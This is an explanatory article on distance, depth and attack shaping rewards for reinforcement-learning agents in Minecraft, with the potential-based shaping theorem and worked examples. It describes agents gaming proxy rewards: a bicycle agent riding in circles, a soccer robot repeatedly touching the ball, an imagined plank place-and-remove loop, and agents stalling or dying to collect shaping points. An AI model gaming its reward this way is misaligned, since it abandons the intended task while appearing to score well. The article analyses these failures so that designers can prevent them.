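# Distance, depth and attack rewards for open-ended tasks, and how agents exploit them

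## Why open-ended tasks need extra rewards

Distance, depth and attack rewards are small extra rewards that researchers add when a task's own reward comes too rarely for an artificial agent to learn from. The agent receives a small reward for getting closer to a target, digging deeper or landing a hit, and the main reward only when it finishes the task. Several research groups have used these extra rewards in Minecraft, a video game in which a player explores a randomly generated world of blocks, gathers materials and makes them into tools.

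Minecraft is open-ended, with no built-in score to maximise and no storyline to follow, so researchers have to write the rewards themselves. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulator with thousands of Minecraft tasks and hand-written rewards for a small share of them. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used that simulator to build Plan4MC, an agent that learns basic skills, such as milking a cow or cutting wood, and strings them together to complete longer tasks.

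### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot learning to put away a mug, which gains reward for placing the mug in the sink and loses some for breaking it.

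The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, what it carries and where the nearest cow is. A Minecraft agent sees only part of the state, since a cow behind a hill does not appear on the screen. At each time step the agent takes one action, such as walking forward, turning the camera or striking. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into the next action. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts that network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start until the task ends or time runs out. Plan4MC's combat training, for instance, allows 400 steps per episode.

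Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones discounted:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Fan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent.

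Both Minecraft groups train mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs episodes with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Both groups get distances from simulated lidar, in which the simulator casts rays from the agent and returns the true distance to whatever each ray hits.

PPO makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. If every episode returns zero, no action does better than any other, so PPO has no basis for changing the policy.

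### Why the success reward alone fails

The simplest reward for a Minecraft task is a success reward, which the agent receives once, on completing the task. In MineDojo, a short program checks the state of the game to see whether the task is complete, for example whether the milk is in the bucket. When the agent receives no other reward, researchers call the reward sparse. A sparse reward is attractive because the agent gets it only for achieving the result. But an untrained agent behaves more or less at random, so learning can start only if random behaviour sometimes succeeds.

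To measure how far random behaviour gets, Yuan and colleagues ran several policies on Minecraft's plains and recorded the greatest distance each one reached from the starting point. One policy picked its actions at random. Another followed a fixed rule of walking forward, jumping and turning now and then. The last was Plan4MC's exploration skill, which had been trained with extra rewards for covering ground.

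| Average greatest distance from the start, in blocks | 200 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Fixed walking rule | 7.1 | 11.7 | 18.0 |
| Trained exploration skill | 12.6 | 18.5 | 25.7 |

Trees are rare on the plains and usually stand more than 20 blocks from the player. After 500 steps, the random policy had covered about a quarter of that distance, in no particular direction. Longer episodes would help little, because the distance it covered grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as expected of a random walk. At that rate, it would need about 8,000 steps to average 20 blocks. Results varied widely between episodes (the spread at 500 steps was ±3.6 blocks), so some runs will occasionally reach a tree by chance.

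Being beside the tree is not enough, though. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained agents at OpenAI to play with an ordinary mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. With those controls a single log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions, or three seconds of steady hitting, even for an agent that already faces the trunk. They put the chance that a naive random policy manages this at

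$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}.$$

The calculation assumes that a random player has a 50% chance of pressing the attack button at each step. Such a player, standing in front of a tree, would need an average of more than three billion years of play to get one log.

The exact figure depends on the controls, which researchers can change. Earlier Minecraft projects used lower frame rates and built-in macros that carried out a whole sequence of attacks. Fan and colleagues also found that jittery action sequences held back exploration, and added a penalty that pushes the policy towards similar choices from one step to the next. Yuan and colleagues limited their agents to a small set of actions, started them close to the animals they needed, and made blocks break ten times faster in one mining skill. These changes make success more likely without changing the reward, but they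 also make the training world less like the game in which the agent will eventually have to act.

Later items take much longer to obtain than a log. Yuan and colleagues count more than ten sub-goals and thousands of steps in mining one piece of cobblestone from scratch, and Baker and colleagues found that a proficient human needs over 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. Even when an episode this long succeeds, the algorithm receives one reward after thousands of actions and has to work out which of them contributed, a difficulty that Dharna and colleagues describe as the credit assignment problem.

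Baker and colleagues tested this difficulty directly by rewarding agents for each item on the way to the diamond pickaxe, starting with logs. An agent that began with random behaviour still collected almost nothing in training runs of about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. It sometimes picked up sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to gather logs reliably. Rewarding milestones helps little if the agent is very unlikely to reach the first one by chance.

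Rewarding milestones helps a lot when the agent can reach them by chance. In *ARM-FM*, Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent in Craftium, a Minecraft-like world. The agent made minimal progress when rewarded only for the final diamond, but consistently completed the whole sequence when also rewarded for sub-goals such as wood, stone and iron. The successful agent also received a description of its current sub-goal as an input, so the added rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

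In 2022, Baker and colleagues described learning most simple Minecraft tasks from scratch under human controls as close to impossible. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 3, which learns a model of the game and uses it to train its behaviour, has since learned to collect diamonds from 1,400 hours of play without any human data. But learning from scratch remains very difficult for algorithms like PPO, which both MineDojo and Plan4MC use. With the success reward alone, Fan and colleagues' agents ended at or near zero on six of eight tasks.

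### Adding shaping terms

With a sparse reward, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, put it, an agent needs many steps before it observes any reward information at all. The remedy they discuss is to make the signal denser. A shaping term is an extra payment that the designer adds to the success reward in order to guide learning. The agent then trains on the total:

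$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} + \sum_i \lambda_i f_{i,t}$$

The first part is the success reward, which Fan and colleagues set to 200 on the step that completes the task and to zero on every other step. Each $f_{i,t}$ is the value of one shaping term at step $t$, and its weight $\lambda_i$ (lambda), which the designer picks by hand, sets how much that term counts relative to the others. If the weights are too low, the shaping terms barely affect the agent's behavior, but if they are too high, hundreds of small shaping rewards can add up to more than the success reward. We therefore can't judge a weight well without knowing how often the agent can receive that term's reward in one episode.

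The hand-written terms in the two Minecraft systems fall into three families:

- A distance term pays the agent for approaching a chosen target, such as a cow or a block of stone.
- A depth term pays for changes in height, downwards while the agent digs for ore and upwards when it has to return to the surface.
- An attack term pays for each valid hit on a creature that the agent is supposed to fight or hunt.

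The two groups seem to disagree about how much work such terms take. Yuan and colleagues call their terms easy to implement for every item in the game and expect them to carry over to robotics. Fan and colleagues wrote dense rewards for only a small subset of their 1,581 automatically checkable tasks, because writing them well takes a lot of work. Both can be right. A distance term takes one line of code when the simulator already has the distance. But MineDojo's simulator does not have the exact location of an ocean or of a portal to another world, so Fan and colleagues wrote no rewards by hand for the tasks of finding them. And for "build a haunted house with zombie inside", another MineDojo task, nobody has a simple test of success, let alone a measure of progress.

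Yuan and colleagues call the shaping terms in Plan4MC "intrinsic rewards", to distinguish them from the "extrinsic" success reward. Elsewhere in the field, an intrinsic reward is usually a reward for novelty or curiosity. *Reward-Zero* (2026), for example, mentions intrinsic curiosity alongside count-based exploration, a method that favours states the agent has seldom visited. The designer must choose a target in advance for a distance reward, whereas a novelty reward requires only a record of where the agent has been. Plan4MC's list of intrinsic rewards contains both kinds. The agent receives one point for every new patch of ground when learning the exploration skill, and rewards for distance and attacks when learning combat skills.

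The term "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces its first use to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and describes the method as the reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. To teach a rat to press a lever, a trainer first feeds it for turning towards the lever, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it. Researchers in robot learning adopted the term in the 1990s. An animal trainer stops rewarding the early approximations once the animal has mastered them, but a reward formula keeps rewarding them unless the designer adds a rule to stop it.

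### What the designer wants and what the simulator measures

A designer who wants milk and rewards an agent for approaching cows is using a measurable proxy for the result. Dharna and colleagues write that shaping rewards can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, but also replace the true objective with a proxy. Approaching a cow usually helps the agent get milk, since it can't milk one from across a field. But training only increases the return, so when the proxy and the result diverge, the agent learns to pursue the proxy.

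Suppose a designer wants an agent to build a wooden hut before nightfall. A hut is hard to recognise automatically, but counting planks is easy, so the designer gives the agent one point for each plank it places. A modest hut takes 60 planks and earns 60 points. Early in training the reward helps, because an agent that used to wander about now places planks. Then the agent happens to knock out a plank with its axe, pick it up and place it again, which earns another point. It can repeat this well over a hundred times in a ten-minute episode. An agent that learns to do so earns more points than one that builds the hut, but has only a single plank and no hut at nightfall.

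This is exploitation, meaning behaviour that earns more of the proxy while doing worse at the intended task. An agent that places planks clumsily and leaves a hole in the roof has failed to learn enough rather than exploited the proxy, and more training may well help it. More training makes the agent with the single plank worse at the intended task, because it gets faster at the behaviour that earns the proxy. The learning algorithm is working correctly in this case, since it has found a high return under the rule it received.

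The designer could subtract a point for every plank the agent removes, which would cancel nearly all of the agent's net gain from each round. Potential-based shaping turns this idea into an exact rule that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains.

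## When an extra reward changes the best behaviour

Two cases show why designers needed such a rule. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles. In the other, a soccer robot kept touching the ball and never tried to score.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn both to balance a bicycle and to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

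On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further from it. The agent collected reward as it approached the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep circling with little risk of falling.

The story has changed in some retellings. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe a bonus for balancing, which leads the agent to circle because turning towards the goal might make it fall. That would be a different mistake from the one Randløv and Alstrøm reported, although the bicycle circles in both versions.

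Parr gives no source for the soccer case. In Parr's account, the designer wants a robot that scores goals and adds a reward for getting to the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, because the rewards for touching add up to more than the reward for scoring. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, rewarded simulated soccer players for getting near the ball and kicking it, but their paper reports no player that got stuck collecting these rewards. The limits they had placed on the rewards would have made doing so pointless.

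### One lap in numbers

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 theorem, reduces the bicycle to a short row of positions leading to a goal. Every ordinary step costs 1 point, the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step towards the goal now earns 2 points and a step away still costs 1. An agent that takes two steps towards the goal and two steps back is where it started, with a profit:

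$$2(-1+3) + 2(-1) = +2$$

Fifty laps earn as much as reaching the goal. The agent could still ride to the goal afterwards, but one more lap first would always earn 2 more points, so it does best to put off the goal forever.

Charging 3 points for each step away removes the profit:

$$2(-1+3) + 2(-1-3) = -4$$

The bonuses and added penalties cancel, leaving only the penalty for the lap's four steps, as before the designer added anything. Klassen does this by giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, from farthest to nearest, and adding the change in potential to the agent's reward. Without discounting, any route that returns to its starting position gains and loses the same amount of added reward, so the designer doesn't need to foresee circles, zigzags or other detours.

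### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next. Write $\Phi(s)$ (phi) for the potential of state $s$, and $s'$ for the state that follows it. The shaping term is

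$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that adding $F$ does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential, including one that ranks the states badly.

The proof uses the Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation breaks this value into the next reward and everything after it:

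$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the states that might come next. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and both add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

The last $\Phi(s')$ can sit inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action $a'$. The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus $F$. So the quantity $Q^* - \Phi$ satisfies the Bellman equation of the task with shaping. With bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, that equation has only one solution, which gives

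$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Within any one state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that this equal reduction holds under any policy, not only the best one. This matters because training rarely reaches the optimum. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best return with shaping also falls 5 points short without it.

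Adding up the payments over an episode gives the same result in a more visible way. After discounting, the first three are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big).$$

Each payment for entering a state cancels against the charge for leaving it one step later. The factor $\gamma$ is there because the charge comes a step later and the agent discounts it once more. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, since only its two ends remain. Over $T$ steps,

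$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent does not control its starting state, so if the last term is zero, every policy collects the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. In an episode that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds this condition to the original theorem.

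The cancellation also works for an agent that sees only part of the world, provided that the simulator calculates the potential from the true state. For example, the sum is the same whether or not the agent can see a cow behind a hill. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all the policies that such an agent could follow.

### Do loops earn nothing?

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) summarises the theorem's effect as no cycle through a sequence of states yielding a net benefit from the shaping. This is exactly right without discounting, but needs care when rewards are discounted because individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

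Take a potential equal to minus the distance to a target, and an agent that stands 20 blocks away. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, standing still earns

$$0.99 \times (-20) - (-20) = 0.2$$

points per step, and a four-step lap that returns to the same place earns about 0.79. This looks like a reason to loiter. But an agent that stands there for ever collects $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$ points in total, and an agent that walks to the target and finishes also collects 20 after discounting. Loitering brings no advantage, so the success reward decides between them.

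Some designers leave out the discount factor and pay the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) separates the two parts of the full formula:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The second part is tiny at each step, but it can add up. In that paper's navigation task, with a limit of 324 steps and $\gamma$ at 0.99, its total can reach 3.24 times the largest distance the agent maintains, measured on the scale of the potential. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the theorem no longer holds exactly if this part is left out. If the potential is minus the distance, leaving it out acts as a small penalty at every step for being far from the target, which will often do no harm.

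### What the necessity half claims

The second half of the theorem concerns added rewards that lack the potential form. Ng and colleagues claim that any such reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the task. For each such reward, there is at least one task in which it changes the best policy. That task may look nothing like the designer's, so the theorem does not show that all other shaping is unsafe.

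The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a term paid the same total on every route between any two given states, the designer could define each state's potential as the total paid on the way there from a fixed starting state, and the term would have the potential form. So a term without that form must pay different totals on two routes between the same states, say 5 points on one and 2 on the other. If the second route is better by 1 point without the term, adding the term puts the first route ahead by 2.

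A designer who knows the task can sometimes rule out such cases. If every way of making a wooden pickaxe requires a log, a single bonus for the first log adds the same amount to every successful episode and cannot favour one successful route over another. The bonus is not potential-based, and in a different task it could change the best behaviour.

### Where an episode ends

Training episodes do end, so the last term of the sum, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, needs attention. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two endings. The first ending earns no reward and the second earns 100. The designer has misjudged them and given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the agent now receives

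$$1000\gamma \quad\text{for the first ending and}\quad 100 + 10\gamma \quad\text{for the second.}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the wrong ending scores 990 and the right one 109.9. The wrong ending scores higher for every $\gamma$ above 10/99 (about 0.1), even though the term has exactly the form in the theorem.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, while leaving that state's potential unchanged in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this fails because the potentials of the states just before the two endings can be unequal in the same way. The zero-potential rule also applies to episodes that run out of time, since the state at the time limit depends on what the agent has done. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives this rule as the only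 requirement on the potential in tasks with finite episodes.

With discounting, ignoring the rule at a time limit does less harm in longer episodes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the leftover is at most 37 percent of the largest potential after 100 steps and 3.9 percent after 324. Without discounting, it does not shrink.

Following the rule can itself create an odd incentive during training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Halfway there, the potential is −0.5, and the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. A step into the lava ends the episode, which raises the potential to zero and immediately earns 0.5.

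Over a whole episode, the agent that dies and the agent that reaches the goal collect the same discounted total from shaping. The theorem therefore holds, and their returns differ only in the task's own reward. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no experience of that reward, so entering the lava may well look like its best move.

### Potentials that change or depend on more than the state

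The original theorem uses one fixed potential for each state. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The vision-language method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on this extension to keep improving its potential while the agent trains.

The extra rewards must still cancel out. If a state's potential is 5 when the agent enters it, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves must also be based on 5. If the designer raises the potential to 8 in between and bases the subtraction on 8, a difference of 3 points remains, and it can depend on what the agent did.

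A potential can also depend on the history of the episode, such as the closest the agent has come to a target so far. Each moment has exactly one history, so the sum still telescopes. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended this idea to potentials that depend on what the agent has learned. They proved that rewards based on these potentials cannot lead to exploitation in meta-reinforcement learning, where training produces an agent that itself learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they proved that such rewards resist exploitation if the potential is bounded and only increases.

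Potentials that depend on the action are more troublesome. A designer might want to favour striking over walking in the same state, but then shaping no longer lowers the value of every action equally. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \big(Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big)$$

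In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any extra reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts. The section on corrections covers methods meant to fix this.

### The same best policy, but different learning

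A neutral shaping term can help an agent learn even though it adds the same total to every policy. Wiewiora explained why by comparing two learners that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. One learner starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives potential-based shaping. The other starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives no shaping.

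Given the same experiences, both learners make identical corrections at every step. The term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ comes from the reward in the shaped learner and from the difference between starting values in the other. Their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so they choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual selection rules.

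Potential-based shaping therefore acts as initial guesses about which states are good. Good guesses steer early exploration, and experience gradually overwrites bad ones. Wiewiora extended the result to related algorithms such as Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. Both Minecraft systems use PPO, which works differently, so the equivalence offers only intuition about them. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training.

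An agent's initial value estimates can greatly affect how long it takes to learn. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, that time grows only polynomially. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

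In theory, the best potential is the true value of each state, meaning the return an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. With that potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. Nobody knows the true values before training, but a designer can approximate them. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid in which each move went as intended 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, so the potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another version, the agent first had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

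Even using the true values as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The agent learned quickly when every entry in the Q-learning table started at zero, but when every entry started at −1 or at 1, it still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. If the entries start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the best one, and if they start too low, it tends to repeat whichever mediocre action it tried first.

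Müller and Kudenko also describe a side effect of the discount factor. When the potential is positive, the agent can be penalised for a small improvement. At a potential of 50 with $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses points for any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5. It can also earn a reward for slightly lowering the potential when the potential is negative. These rewards and penalties cancel out over the episode, but they encourage the wrong steps early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

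### Three grades of shaping term

The guarantee distinguishes neutral terms from the rest, but the rest differ greatly in how much damage they can do. Two useful questions are how much an agent can collect from a term in one episode, before discounting, and whether the agent keeps those points if it never finishes the task.

| Grade | Total from the term in one episode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Grows for as long as the episode lasts | Points for every step towards a goal, with no charge for steps away |
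| Bounded but not neutral | Has a fixed maximum, which the agent keeps even if it fails | A single bonus for reaching a milestone |
| Neutral | The same for every policy from a given start | A potential-based term with zero potential at the end |

The agent that kept placing and removing a single plank was exploiting an unbounded term. Subtracting a point for each removed plank makes the term bounded, because the total can never exceed the number of planks the agent has. But an agent that lays 60 planks in a line still keeps 60 points, the same as for a hut built from 60 planks. A neutral version would take the 60 points back at the end of the episode, so only the success reward would distinguish the hut from the line.

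*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, makes the same distinction between one-time and per-step bonuses. A one-time milestone bonus doesn't accumulate through repetition, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers. Bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

A bounded term can even make failure the better choice. In Grześ's example the agent takes the ending with the high potential, collects its 990 points and never receives the reward of 100. A low maximum reduces this danger. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability $p$ and another with the lower probability $q$, but the second collects up to $B$ more points from shaping. Without discounting, the worse plan wins when

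$$B > (p-q)\,S,$$

where $S$ is the success reward. If success is certain under the first plan and impossible under the second, any $B$ below $S$ is safe. But when the plans succeed in 15 and 5 percent of episodes and $S$ is 200, a bonus of just over 20 points is enough to reverse the choice. Early in training, when all success rates are low, a bounded term therefore has more influence than its size suggests.

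Andre and Teller set strict limits on the extra rewards for their soccer team. They bred the players by genetic programming, which repeatedly selects and recombines the programs with the best scores. They ranked the parts of the score so that each counted for more than all the lesser parts combined. Getting near the ball could change a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it by at most a hundredth, while a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Touching the ball a thousand times could not make up for one missed goal. Once a team had learned to score, the small rewards had no appreciable effect. At the 1998 RoboCup competition, the team finished in the middle of the rankings, with one win, one draw and one loss.

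### When stalling pays

An unbounded term does not always lead to endless loops, because the success reward may be large enough to outweigh it. How large it must be follows from a short calculation. Imagine an agent that could finish the task on its next step. If it finishes, it receives $S$ and the episode ends. If it stalls, it goes on collecting shaping payments of $c$ points per step, after subtracting any step costs. Stalling for ever is worth

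$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

so stalling beats finishing when

$$c > (1-\gamma)\,S.$$

Fan and colleagues used a success reward of 200 and a discount factor of 0.99, which puts the threshold at 2 points per step. At that discount factor, the success reward has to be at least 100 times the payment per step. At a discount factor of 0.999, it has to be at least 1,000 times the payment per step, because an agent that discounts less gives more weight to a long stream of small payments.

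The bicycle loop nets 2 points per four-step lap, or 0.5 per step, and the goal is worth 100, so the loop beats the goal when $\gamma$ is above about 0.995. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, riding to the goal would still be the best behaviour despite the faulty bonus, although the agent might start circling before it had ever found the goal. Parr's version, with a bonus for balancing, is the same kind of stalling problem, since the agent earns more for each second it stays upright and stops earning the bonus when it reaches the goal.

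The threshold is lower when finishing is risky. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the episode, for example because the agent dies, it is worth $pS$ on average. Stalling is then better when $c$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)pS$. For an agent that survives a tenth of its attempts, the threshold in the example above falls from 2 points to 0.2. A beginner may therefore do best to stall under a reward that would lead an expert to finish, and an agent that stalls gets no practice at finishing.

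The same result follows from the potential formula. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. To leave the best behaviour unchanged, the potential would have to rise to zero when the episode ends, which would give the agent a final reward of $c/(1-\gamma)$. A plain bonus per step omits that final reward, so an agent that finishes gives up $c/(1-\gamma)$ in future reward and receives only $S$.

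Real episodes have a time limit, which changes the calculation in two ways. An agent might stall for $k$ steps and then finish. Compared with finishing at once, it gains

$$\big(1-\gamma^k\big)\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - S\right),$$

which is positive under exactly the same condition, $c > (1-\gamma)S$, however short the delay. So above the threshold, an agent that can finish whenever it likes does best to collect payments until the last possible step and then complete the task, as long as $S$ is larger than $c$. Without discounting the threshold is zero, and any positive income makes it worthwhile to wait.

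Timing the finish like this requires the agent to know how much time is left. An agent that cannot tell has a cruder choice between finishing when it can and never finishing. With $N$ steps left, never finishing wins when

$$c > \frac{(1-\gamma)\,S}{1-\gamma^N},$$

or, without discounting, when $c > S/N$. For a success reward of 200, the thresholds in points per step are:

| Steps left | $\gamma = 0.99$ | No discounting |
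|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.06 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 2.04 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0 |

Without discounting, each doubling of the time left halves the reward per step needed to make never finishing the better choice. With discounting, extending an episode beyond 400 steps barely changes this threshold, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards that far away.

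## Distance terms: paying an agent to approach a target

Every distance term is computed from the distance $d_t$ between the agent and its target after step $t$. The reward can depend on that distance at every step, on its change since the last step, or on whether the agent has come closer than ever before in the episode. All three reward the same behaviour when the agent walks straight to a cow, but they differ when it turns back, stands still or has to take a detour.

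### Paying for the distance itself

In the level form, the agent loses points at every step in proportion to how far away it is:

$$f_t = -d_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = -(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T)$$

The losses accumulate until the episode ends, so the agent has an incentive to reach the target quickly, but also to end the episode in any other way it can. Suppose it starts 30 blocks from a cow, walks one block per step and receives MineDojo's success reward of 200 on arrival. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the discounted distance penalties total 397 points and the discounted success reward is worth 149, for a net return of −248. If death ends the episode, an agent that falls into a ravine and dies within five steps loses only about 150 points.

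The designer could instead make the reward positive, for example by using $30 - d_t$. An agent standing next to the cow then earns nearly 30 points per step, and stalling beats a success reward of 200 at anything above 2 points per step. The level form can therefore make an agent rush to end the episode or delay ending it, depending on a constant that looks harmless.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, mostly used a version that rewards the agent only once, at the end of the episode. The agent receives 1 point if it ends within a set radius of the goal. Otherwise it receives a penalty based on its final distance from the goal.

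### Paying for the change in distance

The difference form pays for each block of approach and charges the same amount for each block of retreat:

$$f_t = d_{t-1} - d_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = d_0 - d_T$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the circling bicycle would have earned no net reward. Without discounting, this form also ranks failed episodes from the same start in the same order as Trott and colleagues' single penalty, because both totals depend only on where the agent finishes.

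Yuan and colleagues use the difference form to train one part of Plan4MC's exploration skill, the policy that walks to a given point. The point lies 10 blocks away in one of four directions, and the agent has at most 50 steps to get there. Its whole reward is

$$r_t = 10\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \text{yaw}_t \cdot g + \cos(\text{pitch}_t).$$

The last two parts reward the agent for looking where it is going. The first compares the direction the agent faces with the direction $g$ of the goal, and ranges from 1 when the agent faces the goal to −1 when it faces away. The second, a cosine, is 1 when the agent looks straight ahead and falls to 0 when it looks straight up or down.

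These view rewards are in level form. Walking all 10 blocks earns 100 points. Facing the goal with a horizontal gaze earns 2 points per step, so the agent can earn another 100 over 50 steps without moving. Walking is still worthwhile, since the agent can look and walk at the same time. But the formula has no separate reward for arriving. If the episode ends on arrival, an agent that could reach the goal in 30 steps earns more by waiting just short of it and stepping onto it at the last moment. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the episode ends on arrival.

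Their formula also leaves out the discount factor. As the previous section explained, this adds a small penalty for being far away, compared with exact potential-based shaping. The penalty is $(1-\gamma)\,d_t$ per step, or 1 percent of the distance at $\gamma = 0.99$. With Plan4MC's weight of 10, an agent 10 blocks from its goal would lose 1 point per step, half of what it can get for looking in the right direction.

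### Paying only for a new record

The best-so-far form compares the current distance with the smallest one earlier in the episode:

$$f_t = \max\left(\min_{t'<t} d_{t'} - d_t,\; 0\right), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = d_0 - \min_{t} d_t$$

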